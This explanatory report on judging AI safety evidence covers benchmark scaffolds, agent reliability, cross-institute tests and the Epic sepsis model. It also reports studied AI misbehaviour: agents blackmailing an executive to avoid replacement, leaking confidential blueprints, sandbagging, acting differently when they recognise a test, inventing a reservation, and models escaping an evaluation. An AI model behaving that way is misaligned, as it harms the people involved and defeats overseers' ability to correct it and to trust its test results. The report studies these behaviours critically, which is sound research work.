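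He then added the options to every worker's prompt and reran 200 questions on five models. Opus had given 189 safe answers with direct calls and 157 with map-reduce. With the options restored, it gave 186, recovering about 91% of the loss. DeepSeek and Mistral recovered a little under two-thirds, GPT-5.2 recovered 40%, and Llama 4 recovered nothing. The new prompts also included an instruction to consider the options, so the recovery may not come entirely from restoring the missing information. Still, the missing options are the most likely cause of much of the drop. Longer reasoning is an unlikely cause, because asking the models to reason at length without splitting the task changed their scores by between −0.4 and +5.5 points.

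The 7.3 points are therefore weaker evidence of the models' willingness to do harm than they seem. They also come from only one design of map-reduce. On 50 BBQ questions with DeepSeek, Gringras's version lost 28 points, while a version built with LangChain, a popular toolkit, lost four. In the LangChain version, the workers could see the original question.

An insurer's assistant has no answer options to lose, but its scaffold might drop the system prompt, which is more important because the insurer would put rules there, such as checking a caller's identity before opening a record. In a small pilot with another scaffold, which lets the model decide how to divide up a long input, most of the sub-calls kept the answer options but none received the system prompt.

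### Two models that moved in opposite directions

On the sycophancy benchmark, map-reduce changed the average by less than half a point, but individual models changed much more. Opus 4.6 resisted the user's opinion in 49.0% of direct calls and only 32.2% of map-reduce runs, while Llama 4 went from 11.0% to 29.8%. If a deployer had chosen Opus for its resistance to sycophancy, adopting this scaffold would have cut Opus's lead over Llama 4 from 38 points to 2.4.

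Gringras looked for an explanation in the sub-questions. About half of Opus's mentioned the user's politics, values or stated opinions, compared with a quarter of Llama 4's. Opus resisted the user's view 18.7% of the time when its sub-questions mentioned these things and 46.0% of the time when they did not. Opus may have carried more of the user's views into the sub-questions and then agreed with them. However, he looked for this pattern after seeing the results, and the questions that lead a model to mention the user's politics may already be harder to answer independently.

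### Question format and scoring

Because of the missing options, Gringras tested how much question format matters by itself. He gave five models 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. Open-ended questions produced higher safety scores on bias (99.2% against 94.3%), truthfulness (85.0% against 79.3%) and sycophancy (53.3% against 33.7%). They produced lower scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge (76.2% against 85.4%). Format therefore changed measured safety by about 5 to 20 points, and testing in one format alone could not have shown the size of that gap.

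The format also changed which model looked best. In multiple choice, GPT-5.2 was the least sycophantic, at 57.1% against 42.1% for Opus. With open-ended questions, Opus led 75.0% to 60.0%.

These gaps may reflect how the answers were scored, so they do not show that models behave more safely when they answer freely. Software scored the multiple-choice answers by extracting the chosen letter, while another AI model judged the open-ended ones. A lenient judge would raise the open-ended scores. Gringras found no lenient judgements when he had an AI model audit 30 of the open-ended bias answers, but 30 is a small sample and he did not have people score the answers blind. He also included questions about AI facts as a control, and scores in the two formats were within a point of each other. But there were only ten such questions, and the interval for the difference runs from −16 to +15 points,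 so the control rules out very little.

The scoring rule alone can decide a result. An earlier version of the paper identified refusals by looking for certain words. Under that rule, sub-calls seemed to leak information in 39.3% of cases, compared with 4.4% when an AI judge did the scoring. The keyword rule would have created, reversed or overstated four of the five exploratory findings checked this way.

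Evaluators must also decide how to count answers that the software cannot read. With map-reduce, Opus gave unreadable answers to 5.7% of the multiple-choice questions. Its loss is 14.7 points if these answers are counted as unsafe and 10.7 points if they are left out. Both choices are defensible, because a customer who gets an unreadable answer is badly served but may not be harmed. A deployer comparing two published rates needs to know whether the evaluators counted unreadable answers the same way.

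### Can one number summarise a model's safety?

*Safety Under Scaffolding* also estimates the reliability of a combined score from the four benchmarks. It uses a generalizability coefficient, a measure from psychological testing that is near 1 if differences in score persist when the conditions of measurement change, and near 0 if they depend on those conditions. The estimate is 0.251, which is poor, but its 95% interval runs from 0.000 to 0.879, or from useless to very good. Six models and four benchmarks are probably too few to settle the question. The result is a reason not to approve or reject a model on one combined score, but it does not prove such scores worthless.

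The choice of benchmark explained 15.1% of the variation in outcomes, and the choice of scaffold explained 0.5%. The scaffold figure covers only a scaffold's average effect across models, so a large loss for Opus and a large gain for Llama 4 cancel out. A scaffold can therefore have a large effect on the particular model a deployer uses.

The study has several other weaknesses. Gringras worked alone and built the test software mainly with Opus 4.6, one of the models he was testing. When he removed Opus from the analysis, the map-reduce loss shrank to 5.6 points but remained clear, while the small effects of the other two scaffolds were no longer statistically significant. He also found that the questions he had first registered as a sycophancy test asked for facts about AI, so he replaced them and used the original questions as the control. A configuration error limited the scaffolded runs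 to half the output length he had planned.

For most deployers, the study's largest gap is in what it measured. It covered bias, sycophancy, truthfulness and excessive refusal, which are established proxies for safety and easy to score, but not whether an assistant shows one customer's records to another. The study gives the insurer good reason to test the whole product, but no figure to add to or subtract from the insurer's 0.8%.

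### The same task, run five times

An agent (a model that carries out a task in several steps, usually with tools) may succeed on one run and fail on the next even when every condition is fixed. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) summarises a study of 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The researchers gave agents each task five times, and also reworded instructions, rearranged data and simulated technical faults. Under identical conditions, the same agent often produced different outcomes on the same task.

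Running each task once does not distinguish an agent that always fails the same three tasks in ten from one that has a 70% chance of success on every task, because both score about 70%. With the first agent, the deployer can give the tasks it fails to staff. The second will complete a given task in all five of five runs only 17% of the time, and the deployer cannot know in advance which customers it will fail.

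The agents often coped well with technical faults such as timeouts, but could fail when someone reworded an instruction without changing its meaning. Most also could not predict which tasks they would get wrong. This is a problem for an insurer that plans to have its assistant pass difficult claims to a person, because the assistant has to recognise which claims are difficult.

Average scores also don't show how serious the failures are. The Princeton University researchers went through full transcripts from τ-bench, a simulated customer-service benchmark, and found that the most common violation across all models was a financial error, such as a wrong charge or refund. They also found mistakes in the benchmark's answer key, which made some agents look overconfident when they had been right. Removing the faulty tasks improved almost every agent's score for predicting its own success.

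Across the study's models, which date from early 2024 to late 2025, accuracy rose steadily but reliability improved only slightly. The researchers call their findings preliminary and note that they used few benchmarks. Newer models may be more consistent, but a deployer still should not assume that a more capable model is more reliable.

### The same scenarios in two countries

Government institutes have tried to find out how much results depend on who runs the test. Their International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union, Japan and Singapore. In February 2026 the network published a list of agreed practices and open questions for automated testing, described in NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026).

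The network has also run joint tests. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led one on how well models follow safety rules in different languages, to help build a shared method, according to the Australian Government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). Evaluators can vary the language while keeping the model the same, and for the insurer, language is one of the most important conditions to vary. The network's third exercise, in 2025, tested agents. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) says that the EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the exercise's cybersecurity tests.

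In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026) describe a joint test by the AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea. The institutes agreed on 12 workplace scenarios, and each built its own software to run them. In each scenario, an agent handled sensitive information during an ordinary task, such as processing a refund, with no attacker involved. Each institute ran three models ten times per scenario. The report identifies the models only as A, B and C, so a deployer cannot use it to choose between products.

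The institutes used the same scoring criteria and had the same fourth model play the user and grade the results, but other conditions differed. Singapore simulated some of the tools that Korea ran as live services. Singapore's simulated user talked to the agent directly, while Korea's agent had to call a tool to ask the user anything. The institutes also set different limits on how long a run could last.

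Baek and colleagues conclude that the differences in their scores show how difficult it is to reproduce results with independently built software. On their strictest measure, the number of runs in which the agent met every criterion for both correctness and safety, the agreement was better than that suggests:

| Scenarios | Model | Singapore's runs (of 60) | Korea's runs (of 60) |
|---|---|---|---|
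| Designed by Singapore | A | 10 | 9 |
| Designed by Singapore | B | 35 | 21 |
| Designed by Singapore | C | 14 | 16 |
| Designed by Korea | A | 12 | 12 |
| Designed by Korea | B | 20 | 19 |
| Designed by Korea | C | 10 | 11 |

Five of the six pairs differ by two runs or fewer. The exception is Model B on Singapore's scenarios, where the institutes disagreed about correctness rather than safety. Model B met every safety criterion in all 60 of Singapore's runs and in 59 of Korea's. Even where the totals are similar, results on individual scenarios may differ.

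The percentage of correctness criteria that each model met was less stable. On Korea's scenarios, Singapore ranked the models B, C, A, while Korea ranked them A, B, C. Model C scored 89.7% in Singapore and 74.2% in Korea. Part of the reason may be that Singapore left out runs that the agent did not finish within a set number of steps, including eight of Model C's 60. Counting every criterion in those eight runs as unmet would lower Model C's score to 79.0% and remove about two-thirds of the gap. The same change would widen the gap for Model A from about four points to nine, so something else must also have differed. Because the institutes varied several conditions at once, their tests can show which findings hold in both laboratories but not which condition caused a difference.

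One finding that held in both countries should interest the insurer. In a customer-service scenario, the simulated customer asks about a late delivery and presses for confidential details about suppliers. In Singapore's runs, Models A and C handled the delivery correctly every time but never met all the safety criteria. In Korea's runs, they met 58.3% and 56.7% of those criteria. Model B met all of them in both countries. A test that checked only whether the customer got a correct answer would have missed this difference between the models.

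An agent can also look safe because it fails early. For example, an agent that never sends an email cannot leak anything in one. The institutes marked safety criteria that an agent never reached as "not applicable" and left them out of the safety percentage, but reported how many there were. For Model C on Korea's scenarios, 2.5% of criteria were not applicable in Singapore's tests and 19.1% in Korea's, so Korea's safety percentage for that model is based on fewer criteria.

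The grading was fairly reliable. When people checked a tenth of the runs, they agreed with the AI grader on 99.3% of criteria in Singapore's runs and 95.6% in Korea's. One disagreement concerned an agent that had read only the titles of some software issues, not the sensitive text inside them. The grader marked this as safe handling, but the human reviewer said the agent's handling of sensitive text had not been tested. The simulated user was less reliable. In about 5% of Singapore's runs it started acting as the assistant, and in one flight-booking run it confirmed a reservation that did not exist.

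### When a model recognises the test

Baek and colleagues disguised file paths and filled their systems with plausible data because earlier exercises had shown that agents react to obviously simulated settings. They then searched the transcripts for signs that an agent knew it was in a simulation. Such signs were rare and appeared only in the flight-booking scenario, but the agent's awareness sometimes affected what it did. After a card error, one agent decided it was on a demonstration site and looked for a test payment button. Another could not open the booking site, so it invented a reservation "since this is a demo/test environment" and started adding the flights to the user's calendar.

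In the September 2026 news report *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Kumari writes that Anthropic's models sometimes recognised that they were being evaluated and changed their behaviour. Anthropic says that its methods for measuring this are imperfect and that models may do it more consistently than its researchers believe. It also warns of "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does badly on a test of dangerous abilities. A low score could therefore mean that the model lacks the ability or that it is hiding it.

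Strange behavior in a test doesn't always show that a model recognized the test. When OpenAI's models broke out of a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026 and attacked the hosting company Hugging Face, they were trying to get information about the evaluation. According to Kumari, OpenAI described the models as intensely focused on solving the task but did not conclude that they knew it was a test.

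The effect on a published rate depends on how often the model recognises the test and what it does then. Let a be the share of test runs in which it recognises the test, f₁ its failure rate in those runs and f₂ its failure rate in the others. The reported rate is

R = a·f₁ + (1 − a)·f₂

If the model does not mistake real use for a test, the insurer needs f₂, the failure rate when the model does not recognise a test. Suppose the developer's 0.8% came from 16 failures in 2,000 responses. If the model recognised the test half the time and never failed when it did, all 16 failures came from the other 1,000 responses, and f₂ is 1.6%. If it recognised the test 90% of the time, the failures came from only 200 responses, and f₂ is 8%. These figures are invented. The insurer could not determine which value of f₂ is right from more test runs of the same kind.

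A newer model can also seem safer than its predecessor only because it recognises tests more often. Two generations of a model might both fail 2% of the time in real use and never fail when they recognise a test. If the older one recognises 20% of test runs and the newer one 60%, their reported failure rates will be 1.6% and 0.8%, making the newer model look twice as safe.

A test can also overstate the failure rate. The agent that invented a flight reservation did so because it thought nothing was at stake, and it might have reported the problem honestly to a real customer.

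An evaluator cannot correct for a model recognising a test by discarding the runs in which it mentions one. A model may recognise a test without writing it down, so the number of mentions is only a minimum for how often this happens. The runs with mentions may also be unusual, perhaps because their prompts are the most extreme, and removing them would change the mix of inputs.

The more direct remedy is to make tests harder to recognise. Kumari reports that Anthropic now bases some scenarios on transcripts of real internal work and runs them on realistic infrastructure. This should make the results more relevant to deployers, but it will also make them harder to check, because Anthropic is unlikely to publish the transcripts and an outside team cannot rebuild the tests without them.

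## Showcase demonstrations and what they trade against controlled tests

Some safety evidence comes as a showcase demonstration instead of a failure rate. A showcase demonstration is one run, or a handful, that somebody picked because it shows a behaviour or a safeguard vividly. It might be a transcript in a system card, a video, or a vendor's live session. Evaluators mostly demonstrate failures to show that a model can do something harmful, while companies selling a product mostly show it succeeding.

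A single run is much better evidence of failure than of success. If a vendor tells the insurer that its assistant never reads one customer's records to another, one genuine disclosure refutes the claim, but seeing the assistant refuse correctly once hardly supports it. The upper bound on the failure rate was nearly 3% after 100 clean trials, and the same calculation puts it at 95% after one.

Even that bound assumes the vendor ran the system only once. A vendor can keep trying until the filter stops an attack. If a filter stops only one attack in five, the vendor has an 89% chance of filming at least one success in ten independent attempts, and that film would look just like one of a filter that stops every attack.

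An evaluator may make hundreds of attempts before finding a failure to show. The failure still happened, but it has to be genuine. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 described the model pretending to be blind while trying to hire a worker through the website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) points out that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and did the web browsing for the model. Since the prompts are not public, outsiders cannot tell how much the researcher encouraged the lie.

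### An agent that blackmails an executive

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) describes a widely reported failure. The researchers let Claude Sonnet 3.6 operate a desktop computer as "Alex", an agent that handled a fictional company's email and had instructions to promote American industrial competitiveness. Alex read that Kyle Johnson, a new executive, was about to replace it with a system that had different priorities, and that Johnson was having an affair. Seven minutes before the replacement was due, Alex sent him a message that hinted at what it knew and pressed him to reconsider.

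The researchers had worked to get this result, as lead author Aengus Lynch explains in Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* If a model tried to email the chief executive, the team added a line to the prompt saying he was on a plane, and they kept closing off options until the harmful one looked best. Other emails implied that colleagues had already failed to change Johnson's mind and that his likely successors agreed with him. The team adjusted the prompts to make two models, Sonnet 3.6 and Claude Opus 4, more likely to cause harm. Nobody instructed the models to blackmail anyone, and they could always accept being replaced.

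So far this was a showcase demonstration. Anthropic then turned it into a controlled test. Operating a desktop was too cumbersome for hundreds of experiments, so the researchers supplied the emails as text and ran 16 models 100 times in each condition. They varied whether the model faced replacement and whether its assigned goal conflicted with the company's plans. They also built an espionage scenario, in which a supposed rival asks the agent for confidential defence blueprints. Results for five of the models show how much the conditions mattered:

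| Model | Blackmail, with threat and goal conflict | Blackmail, with threat only | Espionage, with goal conflict only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% | 4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 0% | 44% |

In the control condition, with no threat and no conflict, no model blackmailed anyone, and the only leak was in one of Llama 4's 100 runs. Coming across a secret was therefore not enough to make the models blackmail someone. Anthropic also added direct orders to the system prompt, including one not to use personal affairs as leverage. Opus 4's blackmail rate fell from 96% to 37%, which is a large improvement, but such orders would still be a very poor safeguard.

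With 100 runs, the 96% rate has a 95% interval of about 90% to 99%, but it applies only to that prompt. A small addition to the prompt raised Llama 4's rate from zero to 12%. When Anthropic gave Opus 4 eight different goals in the espionage scenario, the rate ranged from 2% to 84%. *Simple Role Assignment is Extraordinarily Effective for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports outside researchers' results from a simplified blackmail scenario, in which GPT-4.1 blackmailed an executive over an affair 65% of the time and over a bribe 36% of the time. Assigning the model a role in the system prompt, such as "principal", cut those rates to 11% and 8%.

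Models may also have recognised the scenario as a test. In another 500 runs, Anthropic added a notice asking Opus 4 to consider, before acting, whether it was in an evaluation or in real deployment. It blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs where it called the situation real and in 6.5% of those where it called it an evaluation. This suggests that a more realistic scenario could produce more blackmail, but the notice itself seems to have had a large effect. Opus 4 gave no verdict in 13.8% of the runs, and even if it blackmailed in all of those, its overall rate would be at most 30%, compared with at least 86% without the notice. Anthropic cautions that a model's stated reasoning may not reflect what drives its behaviour.

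The insurer can reasonably conclude that an agent with access to private information might use it against someone, and that a written prohibition is not enough to prevent this. The insurer should be careful about giving the assistant a strong goal, such as reducing the cost of claims regardless of the consequences. Anthropic also recommends human approval for irreversible actions and limits on what a model can read. These precautions are worth taking even if blackmail is very rare.

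The insurer cannot conclude how often its own assistant would behave this way. At the time, Anthropic knew of no such case in real use and thought its exact scenarios were unlikely to occur. Anthropic's prompts also placed the affair and the shutdown close together, which may have nudged models to use both. The insurer also should not use the table to choose a model, because the researchers had tuned the prompts on two Claude models and did not look for scenarios that would make the other models misbehave.

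### What a later score of zero means

The published rates are now old. The Jerusalem Post reports that, according to Anthropic, its models from Claude Haiku 4.5 onwards have perfect scores on this evaluation. But Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached a near-zero blackmail rate after training on similar artificial scenarios, yet still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or later models in situations far from that training. A model can therefore score near zero because it has learned to handle this kind of dilemma, without behaving well in very different situations.

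A published demonstration is easier for others to check, but developers can also train on it. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) set out to test whether a different style of reasoning would reduce harmful actions in scenarios modelled on published ones about blackmail and espionage. The models clearly refused the espionage. In the blackmail scenario they refused or hedged, and some of the hedged responses were apparent refusals cut off by the length limit. This left no harm for the method to reduce, and the researchers concluded that a real test would need harder and less public scenarios.

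Other kinds of failure have continued to appear. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) presents case studies of advanced models sabotaging code, mislabelling, assisting fraud and coaching whistleblowers. A deployer that had taken a result of zero blackmail as proof that a model behaved well in general would have been wrong.

### A self-driving car that needed several takes

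In October 2016, Tesla released a video of a Model X driving through California with nobody touching the wheel. According to a caption, the driver was there only for legal reasons and the car was driving itself. Elon Musk, the chief executive, promoted it with the words "Tesla drives itself".

In a deposition for a lawsuit over a fatal crash, Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's director of Autopilot software, described how the company made its self-driving video. KSL's *Tesla video promoting self-driving was staged, engineer testifies*, which carries Reuters' account, reports that Tesla had made a 3D map of the route in advance, drivers had taken control during test runs, and a car had hit a fence while trying to park itself. Zeus News' *Tesla faked self-driving demo, Autopilot engineer testifies* adds that the team needed multiple takes to get a run without human intervention. Elluswamy testified that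 the video was meant to portray what Tesla could build, and "not to accurately portray what was available for customers in 2016".

By this account, the car eventually completed the drive. But viewers did not know how many attempts had failed, or that the car was using technology Tesla had not deployed. Either fact would have changed what a buyer could infer from the video. Elsewhere, Tesla warned drivers to keep their hands on the wheel, but viewers could not have worked out the missing test conditions from that warning.

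The video also came up in a Florida case over the death of Jeremy Banner, whose Tesla hit a truck's trailer in 2019. InsideEVs' *Judge Finds Reasonable Evidence That Tesla, Musk Knew Autopilot Was Defective* quotes the trial judge's remark that the video lacked "any indication that the video is aspirational". The judge allowed Banner's estate to seek punitive damages. Kuntz (2025), writing for the appeals court, reversed that ruling because the estate had not shown the level of negligence that such damages require. The reversal concerns Tesla's legal liability and does not change Elluswamy's account of the filming.

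A vendor could mislead the insurer in the same way without faking anything. The assistant might obey malicious instructions hidden in several claimants' documents before ignoring one, and the vendor could then use only that last document in the demonstration. The insurer should ask how many documents the vendor tried, and whether the product on sale has the same prompts and filters as the one demonstrated. Better still, the insurer could bring its own documents.

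### What chimpanzees have to do with it

Summerfield and colleagues, of the UK's AI Security Institute, criticise research on AI "scheming" by comparing it with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. Scheming means covertly and strategically pursuing goals that conflict with what people want. The ape researchers had remarkable anecdotes, such as a chimpanzee called Washoe signing "water bird" on first seeing a swan. But nobody had counted how often apes produced meaningless combinations, so nobody knew whether chance could explain the meaningful ones. Herbert Terrace, a psychologist who had hoped to show that his chimpanzee Nim could use language, then recorded and counted Nim's signs. He found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it.

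Summerfield and colleagues make four criticisms of research on scheming, which they stress do not apply to every study. One is that it relies on anecdotes, such as the TaskRabbit story. Another is that researchers often lack a hypothesis and a control condition that could rule out more ordinary explanations. In one study of "sandbagging", the researchers instructed a model to give wrong answers to dangerous questions, and it did, which may show only that models follow instructions.

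The third criticism is that the theory behind the experiments is unclear. Many experiments give a model two conflicting instructions, one of which sounds sinister if the model follows it. Researchers may report resistance to shutdown when a model wavers between completing a task and shutting itself down, even though the same wavering between two dessert recommendations would not cause alarm. Running both versions would help to show whether the threat of shutdown affects the model's behavior.

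Summerfield and colleagues criticize exaggerated language, especially words such as "pretending" and "willing", which attribute beliefs and desires to a model. They compare a model to an actor, whose performance as a gangster is weak evidence of how he behaves offstage. They recommend that researchers who publish an anecdote also report how often the behavior occurred and in what circumstances.

Their criticism of the blackmail study is only partly fair. The study's main text describes at length how the scenario blocked other ways of meeting the goal, but they write that Anthropic "admits" this in supplementary material. The study also reports rates and control conditions. Their more important objection is that the rates are weak evidence of how common blackmail would be in less contrived situations. Anthropic largely agrees in its own caveats.

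Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who worked on the study, welcomed the critique and accepted much of it. He argued that the need for controls depends on a study's purpose. A propensity study measures how likely a model is to misbehave, and it needs controls because researchers can get almost any behaviour by asking for it. A capability study tests whether a model could do something if it tried, and one run may be enough if the behaviour is too sophisticated to be luck. Red-teaming, in which researchers attack a system to find its failures, aims to refute a claim such as "the model always follows its rules". Controls matter least for red-teaming, which is how Hubinger classifies the blackmail study.

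Hubinger's argument holds for the claim that models can blackmail. But Anthropic also wrote that most models showed "at least some propensity to blackmail", and it attributed the behaviour to threats and goal conflicts. By his reasoning, those two claims need controls, which the study included.

Hubinger rejected the complaint about language. He argued that if a model plays a character with beliefs and desires, it is accurate to describe the character in those terms, and that users mostly deal with the default assistant character. The insurer does not have to settle this dispute, but it needs to know whether the character in a demonstration resembles the one its customers will meet. A claims assistant is quite different from "Alex", which has a patriotic mission and only a few minutes left.

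A more modest defence treats these studies as "demo papers", experiments that prove a bad behaviour can exist. Most good experiments keep either the set-up or the measure of success simple. A demo paper often has an elaborate set-up, and its success depends partly on whether readers find the scenario realistic enough. Readers who already expect AI to be dangerous tend to be convinced, while others see a contrived story. On this view, readers should tolerate some odd choices in the set-up but be slow to extrapolate from the result, which seems a sensible rule for deployers too.

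### How searching for a failure inflates its rate

Rare behaviour is hard to test for in practice. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Propensity Inference*, set out to measure "unsanctioned" actions, such as a model suppressing a message that recommends discontinuing that model, but they typically saw none in their first scenarios. Like Anthropic, they then modified the scenarios until some appeared, and they had to consider how this affected their results.

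Part of the bias comes from luck. Suppose an evaluator writes 20 versions of a scenario, each with a true failure rate of 2%, and runs each version 50 times. There is about an 80% chance that at least one version will produce three or more failures, a rate of 6% or higher. If the evaluator publishes only that version and its score, the published rate will be at least three times too high. New runs of the same version would bring the rate back towards 2%, an effect called regression to the mean.

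New runs cannot correct the rest of the bias. Some wordings really cause more failures, and an evaluator who keeps those will get a rate that is accurate for the final scenario but far above the rate for scenarios in general. Anthropic's 96% is probably inflated in this way, since luck alone could hardly produce 96 failures in 100 runs.

Adjusting a scenario can also make a factor look like a cause when it is not. Järviniemi and colleagues imagine an evaluator who starts with a scenario in which a model faces discontinuation, and rewrites it until the model misbehaves. The evaluator then removes the threat, and the misbehaviour declines. The threat may have caused the misbehaviour, but the evaluator selected a scenario that produced it with the threat in place, so changing the scenario would tend to reduce the rate anyway. Järviniemi and colleagues call this circular analysis. Anthropic's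 comparison is open to the same objection, because the team tuned its scenarios before it removed the threat and the conflict.

To reduce the problem, Järviniemi and colleagues identified 12 factors that might affect behaviour, such as a goal conflict, a threat to the model or the date in the scenario. They tested each change to a scenario on random combinations of these factors, instead of the one combination most likely to produce misbehaviour. They kept changes that raised the average rate of misbehaviour across combinations, so that the adjustments wouldn't favour any single factor. They also picked the models for these trials at random and preregistered their research questions.

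They then measured how much each factor changed the odds of misbehaviour, where the odds are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not. In their model, the logarithm of the odds is a sum:

log(odds) = b + c₁ + c₂ + … + c₁₂

Here b is a starting level for each combination of model and scenario, and each c is the effect of one factor. A factor that doubles the odds would raise a rate from 1% to about 2%, or from 33% to 50%. Tuning a scenario raises b, so the absolute rate means little, but the factors' effects may still be informative.

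The researchers found that goal instructions and goal conflicts were among the most influential factors across 628,653 runs of 23 models in 11 scenarios. Their large effects were in the expected direction 92% of the time. Threats to the model had less consistent effects. The results therefore support Anthropic's finding about goal conflicts more strongly than its finding about threats, although some of the 11 scenarios were adapted from Anthropic's own.

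Other large effects came from instructions to avoid actions that people would disapprove of, and from instructions to act independently or consult someone. The insurer controls these instructions through its system prompt, so it can try changing them, but it should measure the effect on its own assistant. Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge that they optimised their scenarios to produce misbehaviour and that it is unclear how well the results apply to more natural settings. Much of the misbehaviour was also mild, and some models visibly recognised that they were being tested.

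### What each kind of evidence gives up

| | Showcase demonstration | Controlled test |
|---|---|---|
| Realism | Can show a whole workflow, though often in a contrived situation | Usually simplifies the workflow so that software can run and score it |
| Repeatability | Poor, unless the prompts and settings are public | Good, if another team can get the test conditions |
| Cost | Cheap to show, but the search for a good case may be long | Many runs, plus a control and a scoring method |
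| Persuasiveness | High, even for people who never read statistics | Lower, and harder to explain |
| Risk of selection | High, because someone chose the run and perhaps the scenario | Lower for runs, since all of them count, but someone may have tuned the scenario |

Realism is the least clear-cut of these. The desktop version of the blackmail scenario looked more like real office work than the text version, but both had the same improbable plot. Controlled tests can also be artificial, in more ordinary ways. In Gringras's experiments, for example, the multiple-choice format and simplified scaffolds changed scores a lot.

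The blackmail study was meant partly to persuade. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment-science team as saying the exercise was meant to give policymakers results "visceral enough to land with people". The study did reach policymakers, and was later mentioned in Congress. But according to Transformer, most coverage did not emphasise that the researchers had set out to produce blackmail and had tried repeatedly. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, dismissed the result as easy to engineer. Harry Mayne, a researcher at Oxford, told Transformer that frightening demonstrations are a valid tactic with policymakers, but that people should view them separately from scientific benchmarks.

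Speed is a better reason to accept a demonstration without a controlled test. Summerfield and colleagues concede that when models change every few months, waiting for every possible control could make a study much less useful. Sören Mindermann, who also worked on the blackmail study, told Transformer that the field will keep needing both fast exploration and rigorous experiments. A deployer that hears of a serious new failure should probably restrict the affected tool before waiting to learn how often the failure occurs.

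### Publishing the case with its rate

An evaluator can often provide both. Suppose one wants to know whether a caller can talk an assistant like the insurer's into revealing another customer's medical history. The evaluator writes 30 versions of the call and runs each 50 times. The assistant discloses something in six of these 1,500 runs (0.4%). The evaluator then picks the version with the most disclosures and runs it 500 more times without further edits. The assistant discloses something in 15 of these runs (3%, with a 95% interval from about 1.7% to 4.9%).

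The evaluator also runs another 500 calls as a control, identical except that the caller does not press for the information, and the assistant discloses it once. The evaluator then publishes a transcript with all of these counts and explains that it shows the first disclosure from the 500 new runs, not the most dramatic one.

The transcript shows the insurer's staff what the failure looks like, which a percentage could not. They can learn from the 3% that the failure will recur in this situation, and from the 0.4% that the evaluator had to search for a situation this bad. If the evaluator had published only the transcript and the 3%, the risk team might have mistaken the worst of 30 versions for a typical call. Neither rate applies to the insurer's real calls, because the evaluator wrote all 30 versions to provoke a disclosure.

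The control suggests that pressure from the caller matters, but the evaluator chose a version that produced disclosures under that pressure, so circular analysis could account for some of the difference. The evaluator could check by running all 30 versions with and without the pressure, including those that produced no disclosures. Anthropic published most of what such a record needs for its blackmail scenario, including transcripts, rates, the number of runs, controls and code. It also described how it tuned the prompts, but its post does not give the number of versions it tried, so readers cannot judge how much searching the team had to do.

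## Evidence from systems in use and from tests with real users

Once a product is in use, people other than its developer can compare the developer's figures with what happens in practice. One of the best-documented comparisons concerns hospital software older than today's chatbots.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies electronic medical records to more than half of US hospitals, released a model to warn staff about sepsis. The Epic Sepsis Model scores each patient's risk every 15 minutes, and hospitals can choose the score that triggers an alert. Epic built it from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. Hundreds of hospitals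 later used it.

Epic's documentation listed an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

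*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the model's scores with the outcomes of 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan's health system. The AUC was 0.63. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 hospitalisations, and the model missed 1,709 of these cases (67%) at the alert threshold the researchers used. It still flagged 6,971 hospitalisations (18%). Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, so staff would have had to evaluate about eight patients to find one case.

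The model was even less useful as a supplement to the doctors. Only 183 of the 843 cases it caught were in patients who had not received antibiotics promptly, or one for every 38 patients it flagged.

Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained the gap between the two AUCs in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had identified sepsis patients from billing records, although billing practices differ between hospitals. It had also dated the onset of sepsis from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model can do well on such a test by detecting that a doctor is already worried. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the official US ones and excluded scores from after a clinician had intervened. Singh said that the two sides defined sepsis and its onset differently, and that Epic's analysis was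 not wrong. A hospital buying an early warning system needs results based on the Michigan definition, because it needs warnings that come before clinicians act.

Later work supports this explanation. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the model was no more accurate than a coin toss when the university's researchers tested it using only data collected before patients with sepsis had received treatment or medical tests.

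Epic disputed the 2021 findings in a statement reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* (Jercich). The company said that the researchers had skipped the tuning each hospital should do and had picked a low threshold suited to a rapid response team that wants to check many patients. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms for ordinary doctors and nurses. Epic also presented the 183 patients as a benefit, since staff might otherwise have missed them.

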